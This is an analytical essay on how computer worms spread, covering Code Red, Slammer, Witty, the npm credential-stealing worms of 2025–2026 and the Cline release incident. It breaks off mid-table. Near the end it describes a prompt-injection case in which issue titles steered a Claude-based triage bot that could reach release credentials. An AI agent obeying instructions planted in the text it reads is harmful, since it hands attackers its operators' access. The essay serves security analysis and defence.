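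Their values make b₀ 16 times g, so R starts at 16, far too high for cleaning at that rate to control the worm. But Zou and colleagues chose the values to match the data, and a model with this many adjustable quantities should fit better than one with a single rate. The independent evidence for the two factors is mixed. Router makers reported that the scans overloaded some of their equipment and made it restart, but nobody measured how much this slowed the worm. For cleaning, Zou and colleagues cite the San Diego data, in which more than 150,000 infected machines had gone quiet before midnight. Moore and Shannon wrote in July 2001 that "many" infected machines were patched, restarted or filtered during the day, but in a 2002 paper Moore and colleagues changed this to "a few" and wrote that most machines stopped in the last hour.

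The worm's spread may also have slowed because people went home. At 20:00 UTC it was 4 pm in New York and late evening in Europe, and if many of the victims were office computers, their owners were switching them off. Kolesnichenko, Haverkort and colleagues, in *Fitting a Code-Red Virus Spread Model*, list this possibility alongside congestion and a shortage of uninfected machines. They refitted the San Diego data using only the period before 16:20, and tried starting populations from 500,000 to 6 million vulnerable machines. Populations of up to 2 million fit best, but they caution that the resulting parameters may not be the true ones. Moore and colleagues had assumed 360,000 machines for their curve, and Zou and colleagues a million. Early growth evidently gives a fairly good estimate of b but a poor one of N, the number of machines the worm could infect.

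### How fast people patched

Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues checked a random 10,000 of the originally infected addresses to see whether the machines there had the patch. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. Patching was far too slow to affect a worm that had spread in about five hours.

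The worm began spreading again on 1 August, when its code allowed it to, because some infected machines with wrong clocks had kept it alive. By midnight UTC it had infected about 275,000 addresses, with a peak of nearly 30,000 in an hour. People patched in large numbers only after this, and the patched share of the original victims rose from 32% to 64%. By 14 August it was 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with countries where English is not the main language. University machines had the highest share, at 81%. Some internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers instead of waiting for them to act.

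Staniford also tested the model on the August outbreak. In *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001), he reports estimating b before the growth showed any sign of slowing and using it to predict roughly when the worm would run out of targets. The final fit was b = 0.7, or a doubling time of about an hour. Because the worm's code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues attribute the lower rate than in July to fewer vulnerable machines, a little under 40% of the July number.

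Other measurements suggest that more machines were still vulnerable. In the survey, about 68% had no patch just before the worm returned, and the number of addresses infected on 1 August was 77% of July's total. Part of the difference from the survey may come from machines that did not respond to it. At many internet providers, a large share of the addresses timed out or refused the connection, and some of those machines were probably switched off or behind a filter, where the worm couldn't reach them either. The July total may also be too low a baseline, since the worm stopped spreading while it was still infecting new machines. By all three methods, more than a third of the vulnerable machines were still exposed after 11 days of warnings, enough for a second large outbreak.

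Counts over longer periods are less reliable. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues recorded two million infected addresses, but never more than about 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. Many providers gave a computer a new address whenever it reconnected, so the researchers counted the same machine repeatedly. On some networks, the total number of addresses was 15 times the number of machines infected at once. Machines that shared a connection were undercounted, as they were in npm's count of addresses. Moore and colleagues conclude that addresses do not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours.

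### Code Red II and its preference for nearby machines

On 4 August a different worm began to use the same flaw in IIS. People called it Code Red II because its code contained that name. It was more dangerous than Code Red because it survived a restart and left a back door through which anyone could control the machine remotely. It also waited a day before spreading, so an owner who noticed the scanning and checked that day's connection logs would find nothing unusual.

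Code Red II mostly tried addresses similar to that of the machine it had infected. Internet addresses at the time had four parts, and machines in one organization often shared the first two. The worm made three-eighths of its attempts on addresses that shared the first two parts with the infected machine, half on addresses that shared at least the first, and the remaining eighth on completely random addresses. As a result, it was about 25,000 times as likely to try a particular machine that shared the first two parts as a worm that scanned all addresses evenly.

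Targeting nearby machines helped the worm spread. Machines on the same network often run the same software, so a worm that found one vulnerable machine had a good chance of finding another nearby. Connections between nearby machines also tend to be faster. And once the worm got past an organization's firewall, it could attack machines inside that it could not reach directly from outside.

Code Red II's preference for nearby addresses also breaks the SI model's assumption of equal mixing. Staniford and colleagues did not attempt a better model, which would need to describe how vulnerable machines cluster. The worm was hard to measure too. The San Diego block contained no vulnerable machines, so no copy of Code Red II searched it as its own neighbourhood, and the monitors recorded no noticeable rise in probes when the worm appeared.

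## Slammer in 2003, which outran every human response

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Code Red had infected about 359,000 in just under 14 hours. Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, shortly after midnight in New York. It attacked Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, and MSDE, a related database engine that other companies built into their own products. It only copied itself, but the copying disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals.

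### How good the figures are

Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes, which is the source of the usual figure of 75,000 machines. The count is a lower bound because they monitored only about one address in 16,000. Mistakes in the worm's random number generator also confined each copy to part of the internet, so many copies never tried a monitored address.

The worm's peak of 55 million probes a second, after about three minutes, is better established. Every dataset covering a known share of the internet's addresses confirmed it, although the most precise recording, at the University of Wisconsin, stopped after 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

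The monitors could not show when each machine was infected. The claim that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes therefore seems to be an inference from the probing rate, but a safe one. With 4.3 billion possible addresses, 55 million probes a second averages one probe per address every 78 seconds. If the probes landed at random, they would reach 90% of addresses within three minutes at that rate.

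The best-known figure, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, comes from an earlier report by the same team. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, give it for the first minute only, with a margin of one second either way. They estimated that each infected machine infected seven others a minute. If b is that rate, 8.5 seconds is about 1/b, but the doubling time in the SI model is about 6 seconds. The 37 minutes they quote for Code Red is probably also 1/b.

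The formula for random scanning gives slower growth. The team measured an average of about 4,000 probes a second from each infected machine early on. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, b is about 4.2 per minute and the doubling time is about 10 seconds. Reaching b = 7 at that probing rate would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines, which is possible because 75,000 is a minimum. The real doubling time was probably between 6 and 10 seconds, so 8.5 seconds is a reasonable working figure.

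### Why one message was enough

Code Red spread over TCP, the protocol that carries web pages. TCP requires two computers to exchange messages to set up a connection before either sends any data, so Code Red spent most of its search time waiting for replies. Slammer used UDP, a simpler protocol that lets a computer send a message without first checking whether another computer is there to receive it. The whole worm was 376 bytes long and fit in a single message.

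An infected machine therefore never had to wait for a reply, so it sent copies as fast as its internet connection could carry them. Moore and colleagues call Code Red latency-limited, because waiting for replies slowed it down, and Slammer bandwidth-limited. In principle, a machine with a connection of 100 megabits a second could send more than 30,000 copies a second, and the fastest machine they observed sent 26,000.

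Slammer's average of 4,000 scans per second was about 850 times the minimum rate that Zou and colleagues calculated for Code Red. But Slammer had only about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, so its transmission rate was somewhat under 200 times Code Red's.

### Sixteen doublings in theory, ten minutes in practice

At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes 75,000 after just over 16 doublings, or about 140 seconds. The spread is slightly slower in the SI model because the worm runs out of uninfected machines. In that model, it infects half of the 75,000 by 140 seconds and reaches 90% 27 seconds later.

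Congestion explains most of the remaining delay. The data followed the SI curve very closely at first, but the number of probes per second abruptly stopped rising. About 14,000 machines sending at the early average rate would have been enough to produce the peak of 55 million probes a second. After that, new copies mostly competed with older ones for the same connections, and some networks failed completely under the load.

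Once the total number of probes per second stopped rising, growth was no longer exponential. The worm could find about 1.3% of the remaining uninfected machines each second, however many copies were running. If it had infected 14,000 machines when it reached its peak scanning rate, it would have needed almost three more minutes, or nearly six in total, to infect 90% of vulnerable machines, and longer to reach those on networks that had failed. The evidence that congestion slowed the worm is clear for Slammer but was mixed for Code Red.

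The same congestion caused nearly all the harm. *Slammer* (APNIC, 2023), a retrospective by the network engineer John Kristoff, describes how a handful of infected machines filled the whole external connection of the university where he worked. The worm disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle and some of Bank of America's cash machines. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that it also disrupted two important systems at a nuclear power plant.

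### Why a six-month-old patch did not prevent it

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, 185 days before the worm appeared. Dacey told Congress that people could have prevented the damage by installing the patch effectively. Berinato (2003) disagrees, calling Slammer unstoppable in *FrankenPatch*, an article in a magazine for technology managers.

Berinato's case rests largely on how hard the patch was to apply. Administrators had to move files by hand and change system settings, and many feared breaking a database their organization depended on. Some banks required six weeks of testing before installing any patch. Vaas (2003) reports in *Laborious Updates Leave SQL Databases Unpatched* that even some database administrators inside Microsoft had not installed the patches.

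Some administrators who installed the fix later lost it. In October 2002 Microsoft released a larger security patch that included the fix, but it sometimes interfered with SQL Server, so the company issued a correction two weeks later. The correction contained an old, vulnerable version of a file that the security patch had replaced. Microsoft (2002) warned that anyone installing the correction after the security patch must answer "No" when asked whether to overwrite existing files, because answering "Yes" would make the server vulnerable again. Microsoft released a version with both fixes and an automatic installer on 26 January 2003, the day after the outbreak.

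Other people did not know they had anything to patch, because MSDE ran in the background of about 130 products from other companies. A Boston hospital had patched its SQL Servers but still caught the worm through MSDE. Developers today have a similar problem with the packages that other packages pull in.

A correctly patched machine was safe from Slammer, as Dacey says, but partial patching would hardly have slowed the worm's spread among the unpatched machines. The transmission rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so if administrators had patched half of them, the doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 17. To slow Slammer to Code Red's pace, they would have had to patch all but about 300 of the 75,000 vulnerable machines.

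### Blocking port 1434

Every UDP message carries a port number that identifies which program on the receiving computer should handle it. Slammer sent all its messages to port 1434, and operators quickly worked this out and told one another by email. About an hour and a half after the worm appeared, Ashdown (2003) advised other operators in *New worm / port 1434?* to block UDP messages to that port in both directions. About three hours later, Call (2003) wrote in the same discussion that the worm made up almost 20% of his network's traffic and that he had blocked the port everywhere his network connected to other networks.

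The blocks relieved the congestion but, as Moore and colleagues put it, "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", because even the earliest came long after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could. The researchers concluded that defences against such fast worms have to work automatically. They also pointed out that people noticed Slammer because it kept sending packets. If it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and the owners of many infected machines might never have found out.

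Still, the filter was an unusually easy way to stop the worm's traffic. Existing routers could already block by port number, and hardly anyone used port 1434 for essential communication across the internet, so almost everything they discarded was the worm. Network operators could also block the port without help from the owners of the infected machines. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had used the port for web pages, or the one for looking up internet names, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

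Even so, many large networks were reluctant to block the port, because they saw their job as delivering traffic rather than inspecting it. Those that did often left the block in place. Kristoff reports for APNIC that in 2023 he found the filter still working at one US university, although several weeks of monitoring on about 300 machines turned up no copies of Slammer.

A compromised coding agent's traffic would probably be harder to block at the network level than Slammer's. Agents contact package registries, code-hosting services and model providers through ordinary web connections, and blocking those would disrupt developers' work. Malicious text is also harder to filter than a port number, because the same instruction can be worded in many ways.

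The closest equivalent is a single package release or plugin that all the victims download from the same source. The operator of that source can withdraw the one version without affecting anything else. Unlike the filters of 2003, this prevents new infections as long as some machines haven't downloaded it yet. Withdrawing releases works less well if the worm publishes a new poisoned one from each victim's account, because the operator then has to find and remove them all.

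Kristoff also tried a defence that worked without recognising the worm. His university limited the UDP traffic leaving each local network to a tenth of the connection's capacity. Ordinary programs almost never needed more. An infected machine could still send copies, but more slowly, and it was easy to spot because it hit the limit.

### Witty and the safety of small numbers

Before Slammer, attackers had not considered 20,000 or fewer vulnerable machines a promising target for a worm that picks addresses at random, because so few of its attempts would reach one. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

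The Witty worm confirmed this on 19 March 2004. It attacked firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), so every victim was running software meant to protect the machine. ISS had announced the flaw Witty exploited and released corrected versions only the day before. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines and had reached most of the vulnerable ones after about 45 minutes.

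Mikko (2004) argues in *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, that 12,000 is probably too low, because some machines broke down almost immediately and firewalls hid others from the monitors.

Like Slammer, Witty fitted into a single UDP message, and bandwidth limited how fast it could send copies. At the worm's peak, each infected machine sent an average of 970 copies a second. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for random scanning gives a doubling time of a little over four minutes. At Code Red's rate of 4.7 attempts a second, the doubling time would have been almost 15 hours.

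Witty also had a head start. The monitors saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far more than random scanning could have found. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) traced most of them to a single US military site and concluded that the attacker had started from a list of machines known to be vulnerable. Starting with 110 machines instead of one saves nearly seven doublings, or about half an hour at the rate calculated above.

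Witty gradually destroyed the machines it infected by overwriting random parts of their disks. This damage, along with filtering and cleanup, left half of them inactive after 12 hours. In the SIR model, that corresponds to a removal rate g of about 0.06 per hour. The transmission rate b was nearly 10 per hour, so R was well over 100. Witty had no new machines left to infect long before the removals could affect its spread.

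Shannon and Moore conclude that relying on users to install patches has "failed spectacularly", since Witty's victims had bought security software and still had only a day to update it. But their data cover only the machines Witty infected, so it isn't known how many ISS customers escaped by updating within that day.

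## The npm worms of 2025 and 2026, which spread through stolen developer credentials

The worms that have spread through npm since September 2025 steal developers' publishing credentials and use them to release poisoned versions of those developers' own packages. They can infect fully patched machines, unlike Code Red, Slammer and Witty, which each exploited a flaw in a program and could not infect a machine with the right patch. The closest precedent is the Morris worm, which guessed passwords and followed trust lists to log in as ordinary users.

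### How one stolen credential leads to the next

The cycle starts when a developer or a build server installs a poisoned package, whose install script runs the malicious code. The code collects credentials for npm, cloud services and GitHub, a code-hosting service. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a government advisory, the worm then logs in to npm as the compromised developer. It adds itself to other packages that the developer maintains and publishes them as new versions. When somebody else installs one of these, the cycle repeats.

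The worm doesn't need an unpatched flaw, because it relies on install scripts and publishing credentials working as designed. Users also have little reason to be suspicious. When Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took apart a package infected that August, it found the original code intact and still working.

The attacker has to poison the first package by some other means. Unit 42 (2025) thinks the first worm may have begun with emails that imitated npm and asked developers to update their login settings. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), by the cloud-security company Wiz, confirms that the attacker started the second worm by abusing automated workflows that ran code proposed by outsiders. The weakness was in how some projects had set up those workflows, and the worm needed it only to get started.

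For a worm like this it makes sense to define R by publishing account:

R = n × p

Here n is the number of machines that run the malicious code from one account's packages before somebody removes those packages. The second factor, p, is the chance that such a machine yields a working credential for an account the worm doesn't already have. Most people who install packages publish none, so p is small, but n can be very large. If 5,000 machines run the code and one in 2,500 yields a new account, R is 2. The published counts don't give n or p for any of these worms, but the formula helps us judge the defences.

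### The two waves of 2025

GitHub learned of the first worm, Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025. The worm compromised over 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports the removal of more than 500 packages.

That figure may be a count of versions, not packages. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, a news digest, reports 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions from dozens of maintainer accounts. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) puts the September total at about 180. None of these sources counts infected machines.

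The second wave began on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) combined lists from seven security companies, for a total of 796 poisoned packages and 1,092 versions. The worm poisoned at most 100 packages with each stolen npm credential, so it must have used at least eight publishing accounts. It also took data from over 500 GitHub user accounts in more than 150 organisations. Datadog calls the number of accounts a lower bound.

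Researchers could follow this wave closely because the worm posted the stolen data in public GitHub repositories. Wiz at first counted about 1,000 new repositories every half hour. By 25 November, Unit 42 had found more than 25,000 under about 350 users, and Wiz later collected over 30,000. These counts don't show how many victims there were, because a build server that starts afresh for every job may post nearly the same data each time, and many victims' data ended up under somebody else's account.

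Wiz came closer to counting machines. It recovered about 24,000 files describing the systems on which the malware had run, about half of them distinct. From these it estimated that only 23% of infections were on developers' machines, with most of the rest evidently on build servers. If that share holds for the distinct files, about 2,800 of them came from developers' machines, though one machine could have produced several.

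The last poisoned package that Datadog saw appeared at 6 pm UTC on the first day. Wiz was still finding new infections a week later, including more than 200 new repositories in just over 12 hours on 1 December, apparently because victims were still installing releases from the first day. By then the spread resembled a common-source outbreak with long exposure, in which victims are infected over time by a shared source rather than by each other.

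The code also reached two places outside npm. A service that automatically mirrors npm packages for Java developers copied one poisoned release into the main Java package store, and the attacker used another stolen credential to poison an add-on for code editors. Wiz saw no active spread in either place.

### Smaller outbreaks in spring 2026

CanisterSprawl appeared in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two security companies, Socket and StepSecurity, detected it and that it spread through stolen npm tokens. It is named after the canister that received the stolen data, a program that was hard to shut down because it ran on a blockchain network. SC Media (2026) reports that Socket counted 22 packages since 8 April, compared with 141 for CanisterWorm, a similar campaign in March. Both figures cover only packages.

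On 11 May the Mini Shai-Hulud worm compromised over 170 packages in npm and PyPI, the equivalent store for Python, according to *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026). VentureBeat reports that the poisoned npm releases were available for about three hours. The worm's source code became public the same month. Unit 42 points out that anyone can now reuse it, so similar code in two attacks no longer shows that the same people are behind both.

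Package counts can make an outbreak look faster than it is. In June the Miasma worm infected 32 packages in 72 seconds, according to CyberSensus' *Two Separate npm Attacks, One Very Bad Week for Developers*. But all 32 were in one namespace, a group of packages owned by the same organisation. A single stolen credential could have been enough to infect them all, in which case the worm had spread to only one new publisher.

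### ChainDrop

ChainDrop, the largest of the 2026 outbreaks described here, began on 4 August with keyv, a data-storage package. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, written for StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions poisoned in under four hours. The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and poisoned 11 of his packages. The worm then poisoned the other 433, many of them in several old versions as well as a new one. The times in the table come from Likhith's chronology.

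| UTC, 4 August | Minutes since first release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | 0 | The first poisoned version of keyv appears |
| 09:38 | 3 | The first package from another publisher follows |
| 10:09–10:14 | 34–39 | The attacker releases nine more of the same maintainer's packages |
| 10:17 | 42 | Somebody raises a public alarm |
| 10:39 | 64 | npm begins removing poisoned versions |
| about 11:15 | 100 | npm makes an older, clean keyv the default again |
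| 13:20 | 225 | The last poisoned release in StepSecurity's count appears |
| 18:10 | 515 | All 11 original packages are clean, but two of the worm's own releases are still the default |

In its later releases, ChainDrop published each victim organisation's packages with that organisation's own credentials, which makes it a worm by the test set out earlier. Individual links in the chain of infection are less certain, because a valid login doesn't show when the credentials were stolen. The release three minutes after keyv could have come from a build server that installed keyv immediately, or from a token stolen in an earlier campaign.

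Growth looks much less explosive by publisher than by package, because six namespaces account for 385 of the 433 packages. By 10:39, an hour after its first release, the worm had reached eight namespaces. It reached at most six more in the next two hours and 40 minutes, not counting 26 packages that belong to no namespace. That doesn't look like exponential growth, but these times don't show whether npm's removals slowed the worm or it was running out of publishers to infect. R is also unknown. If all the victims caught the worm directly from the first 11 packages, the first account infected at least 14 others and there was no third generation, but if they caught it from one another, R was lower and the chain longer.

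Other counts of ChainDrop use different units. Microsoft reports more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports over 1,300 versions, which Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, seems to have misreported as 1,300 packages. Unit 42 detected the worm running in 10 separate environments. It also found 453 repositories under five GitHub accounts that matched the worm's pattern, but the oldest dated from 11 May, so ChainDrop can't have created all of them on that August day.

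The number of infected machines is unknown, and the download figures in the headlines are a poor estimate of it. Likhith gives about 154 million downloads of keyv a week, or 1.5 million in the 100 minutes when the poisoned version was the default. But weekly downloads count every version of a package. The poisoned release was version 6, and a project that asks for version 5 doesn't move to 6 automatically.

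Attacks from this family of worms continued into the autumn. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. On 8 October an attacker put malicious code in one version of a package from Tensorlake, which makes sandboxes for AI agents. Trent writes that the code skipped most build servers, apparently because its author preferred developers' machines, and that researchers spotted it within minutes. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, and Trent reports no further packages infected from it.

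### A network with a few very large hubs

How far such a worm can spread depends on who installs whose packages. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped this for npm. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, while 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages. npm has grown a great deal since then, so the figures are out of date, but influence was still uneven among maintainers when the later worms spread.

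*Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian-language report on ChainDrop, notes that 1,703 packages depend on keyv. Wiz attributes over 60% of infections in the second wave of 2025 to two of the 796 poisoned packages, and concludes that removing a few packages can greatly reduce the damage. In a network model, the same unevenness raises the spectral radius, which makes it easier for a worm to spread.

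AI agents are adding to the number of package installations. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by the security company Bloom across dozens of organisations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies. The article also gives a figure of two or three direct installations a day for developers' machines, which matches 350 a month only if the daily figure is per agent, since developers ran five or more agents. More frequent installation increases n, but by less than these numbers suggest if agents fetch the same few packages repeatedly.

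### Credentials shared between victims

Network models usually give each machine a fixed set of contacts, so malware can't spread further from a developer who publishes nothing and has no useful credentials. The second wave of 2025 partly removed this limit. Datadog found that when the malware found no GitHub login on a machine, it searched GitHub for data stolen from earlier victims and used one of their logins instead. An infected machine could therefore act through the account of someone its owner had never dealt with. The malware used these logins to post the new victim's data rather than to poison more packages, so the effect on spread was probably small.

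ChainDrop posted some stolen GitHub tokens publicly, where other copies of the worm could search for them and keep the ones that worked, according to Unit 42. Microsoft found that the worm could also use GitHub credentials to alter shared projects, including their settings for AI coding tools, so that the projects infected the machines of developers who opened them later. Together, these features could give an infected machine new contacts during the outbreak, and more of them as the number of victims grew. The transmission rate b would then rise over time, whereas it is constant in the simple models.

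A model would need to track the leaked credentials separately from the machines. If I is the number of infected machines, a the number of credentials each one leaks per day, and r the share of leaked credentials that people revoke per day, the number c still usable changes as

dc/dt = a·I − r·c

Cleaning every machine brings I to zero, but c falls only as people revoke the stolen credentials. Wiz found that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked about a week after the second wave began. If people revoked them at a steady rate, r was at most 7% a day, and half the tokens would have been usable for at least nine days. By comparison, ChainDrop reached eight namespaces in about an hour.

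An outbreak can therefore restart even after no infected machines remain. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker can hold back some stolen tokens and launch a new campaign weeks or months later. Such a campaign could begin from many accounts at once, as the Witty worm began from 110 machines, so it would be unlikely to die out by chance.

### What npm changed

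Removing packages lowers n, the number of machines that run the code. In September 2025 GitHub also blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the malware. GitHub believes the worm could have led to an endless series of attacks without this and the help of maintainers.

The longer-term plan mostly aimed to reduce p, the chance of finding a usable credential. GitHub announced that it would withdraw npm's older "classic" tokens, limit new publishing tokens to seven days and require a second login step for releases from a developer's own machine. Hackread gives 9 December as the date for revoking the classic tokens, about two weeks after the second wave arrived. Most of the tokens that Wiz found still working would have expired under a seven-day limit, but the limit does little against a worm that uses a token within minutes.

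The plan's other main element, trusted publishing, replaces the stored token with short-lived credentials. A project tells npm which repository and automated workflow build its releases. The workflow then proves its identity each time it runs to get a new credential. npm can also attach provenance, a signed record of the source code and workflow that produced the release. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025, two months before the first worm.

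More changes followed in 2026, which GitHub (2026) lists in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*:

- Since May, maintainers can choose staged publishing, in which a new release waits until someone approves it with a second login step.
- Since June, an important account can't publish for 72 hours after its email address changes or someone uses a recovery code.
- Version 12 of the npm program, announced in June, no longer runs install scripts unless the user has approved them.
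- Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits until a release is three days old, except for security fixes.

Turning off install scripts would have had the largest effect on the earlier worms. In the second wave, 99% of the infections that Wiz examined came from an install script. ChainDrop still relied on one in August 2026, so evidently enough machines ran an older npm or had approved scripts. Attackers can also run malicious code without install scripts. In July, Microsoft (2026) described a compromise of packages from AsyncAPI, a software project, in which the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package. Microsoft doesn't describe that attack as a worm, but a worm could use the same trigger.

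The three-day wait looks well suited to these outbreaks, since npm restored a clean default version of keyv within two hours. The wait can work without other users being infected first, because security companies scan new releases, and StepSecurity flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. But Dependabot's rule covers only updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer or agent that installs a package directly needs a similar setting in npm itself, which Microsoft recommends.

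npm scans every release too, but at that volume it can't simply block whatever looks suspicious. Developers publish over 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of new packages each day contain malicious code, according to GitHub. A person confirms each detection before npm acts, because even a 1% error rate would block hundreds of legitimate releases a day. ChainDrop produced about ten poisoned versions a minute.

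Withdrawing a release also leaves copies behind. Unit 42 found that a project's lockfile, which records the exact versions it uses, can keep requesting the poisoned version after npm has restored the clean one. Company caches and prepared build systems may also contain copies. Revoking credentials may be risky too. Likhith warns that ChainDrop installs a program that reacts when someone revokes a stolen GitHub token, and advises victims to remove the program before revoking the token. Unit 42 found the installer in its sample but no sign that the worm ever ran it.

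### Valid signatures on poisoned packages

Until August 2026, missing provenance was a useful warning. In March, attackers used a stolen token to publish a malicious version of the popular package axios by hand, and the missing provenance revealed the attack. But the 11 packages that started ChainDrop had valid provenance. The attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to add the malicious code through commits, which are recorded changes to the source code. The projects' own workflows then built, signed and published it. Likhith writes that provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized".

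Provenance still works as designed, and investigators used keyv's provenance record to identify the exact change the attacker made. But a tool that accepts any release with a valid signature would have accepted the attacker's release of keyv. Staged publishing might have stopped it, since the attacker apparently controlled the maintainer's GitHub account but not the second login step for npm.

The other 433 packages are better evidence for trusted publishing than against it, because the worm mainly poisoned them with stolen tokens. Microsoft found that the worm checked whether each token could publish without a second login step. GitHub had announced 11 months earlier that it would restrict such tokens, but many organisations evidently still had some that worked. Unit 42 also found code for obtaining a credential through trusted publishing itself, from inside a project's workflow. The code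 could run in only one named project, and Unit 42 never saw it run.

Trusted publishing also had a flaw, which became public in October 2026. npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, Adebayo reports. GitHub names can be reused, so someone who took over a project's old name could have published as that project without stealing any credential. Bloom, which discovered the flaw, found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages, though that doesn't mean anyone had tampered with it.

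## The Cline release of February 2026, in which one coding agent installed another

On 17 February 2026, about three months after the second npm worm, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a new version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its install script put a second agent, OpenClaw, on the same machine. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the release did little harm as far as is known. But the attacker may have got the credential by manipulating a third agent, a bot that sorted Cline's bug reports, and some people saw the incident as a preview of a worm that spreads through agents.

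### Eight hours on npm

According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the release went out at 11:26 UTC, or 3:26 am on the US west coast. It differed from the previous release only in its install script and version number. It affected only Cline's command-line program, not its add-ons for code editors. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later.

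The monitoring firm StepSecurity had flagged the release at 11:40, 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that it looked wrong because somebody had published it by hand from an ordinary account, without provenance, while earlier releases had come through trusted publishing and had provenance. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, adds that Cline's maintainers had apparently left older tokens working when they set up trusted publishing, which let the attacker bypass it.

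The clean version came 7 hours and 43 minutes after the alert. Likhith's chronology has no entries in between, and it isn't clear when anyone told Cline. During those hours, the fast detection helped only users whose own tools blocked the package. The bad version had about 4,000 downloads. If these were spread evenly over the eight hours, about 120 came before the alert, and withdrawing the version then would have prevented the other 97%.

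Deprecating a version also doesn't delete it. Plate found the file still available, although by then anyone who asked for the newest version of Cline got the clean one.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the headline of a blog post that mistook 4,000 downloads for 4,000 computers. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Therefore, 4,000 is roughly Cline's normal traffic, including any build servers and bots that download it routinely. Microsoft provided better evidence that the script ran on real machines. It noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), but its statement gave no number.

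### Was OpenClaw running?

OpenClaw works on its user's computer, where it can run commands and read the whole disk. Likhith considers it a particularly dangerous program to install secretly, because it has a background service that restarts after every reboot and that an attacker could use to control the machine. But according to Plate, the release neither installed nor started that service. An LWN reader pointed out that OpenClaw also does nothing until someone gives it a key for an AI model.

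The advisory supports Plate, because the only addition it describes is a script that installs the OpenClaw package. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script fetched the newest version. OpenClaw probably went unused on most of the affected machines.

The package manager ran the script while installing Cline, before anyone had started the agent. Cline's AI model did not decide to install anything, so it is also a little misleading to say that one agent installed another. The same script would have worked in a package that had nothing to do with AI. Of the three routes between developers' machines described earlier, this release used a stolen credential and automated tooling. If an agent was manipulated, that happened earlier, on Cline's side.

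### The bot that read strangers' bug reports

In December 2025 Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent, based on Anthropic's model Claude, to read and answer new issues (bug reports and requests posted on GitHub). It started automatically whenever anyone with a GitHub account posted an issue, and it could run commands. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that the title of each issue was inserted directly into the agent's instructions. A stranger could therefore steer the agent by putting instructions in a title, an attack known as prompt injection. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and the agent followed the instructions in the title every time.

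The bot had limited permissions, but an outsider who controlled it could interfere with the automated process that released a test version of Cline every night. That process held publishing credentials that also worked for ordinary releases. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms all of this, and also that nobody dealt with Khan's private report until he went public more than five weeks later.

| Date | Event |
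|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot |
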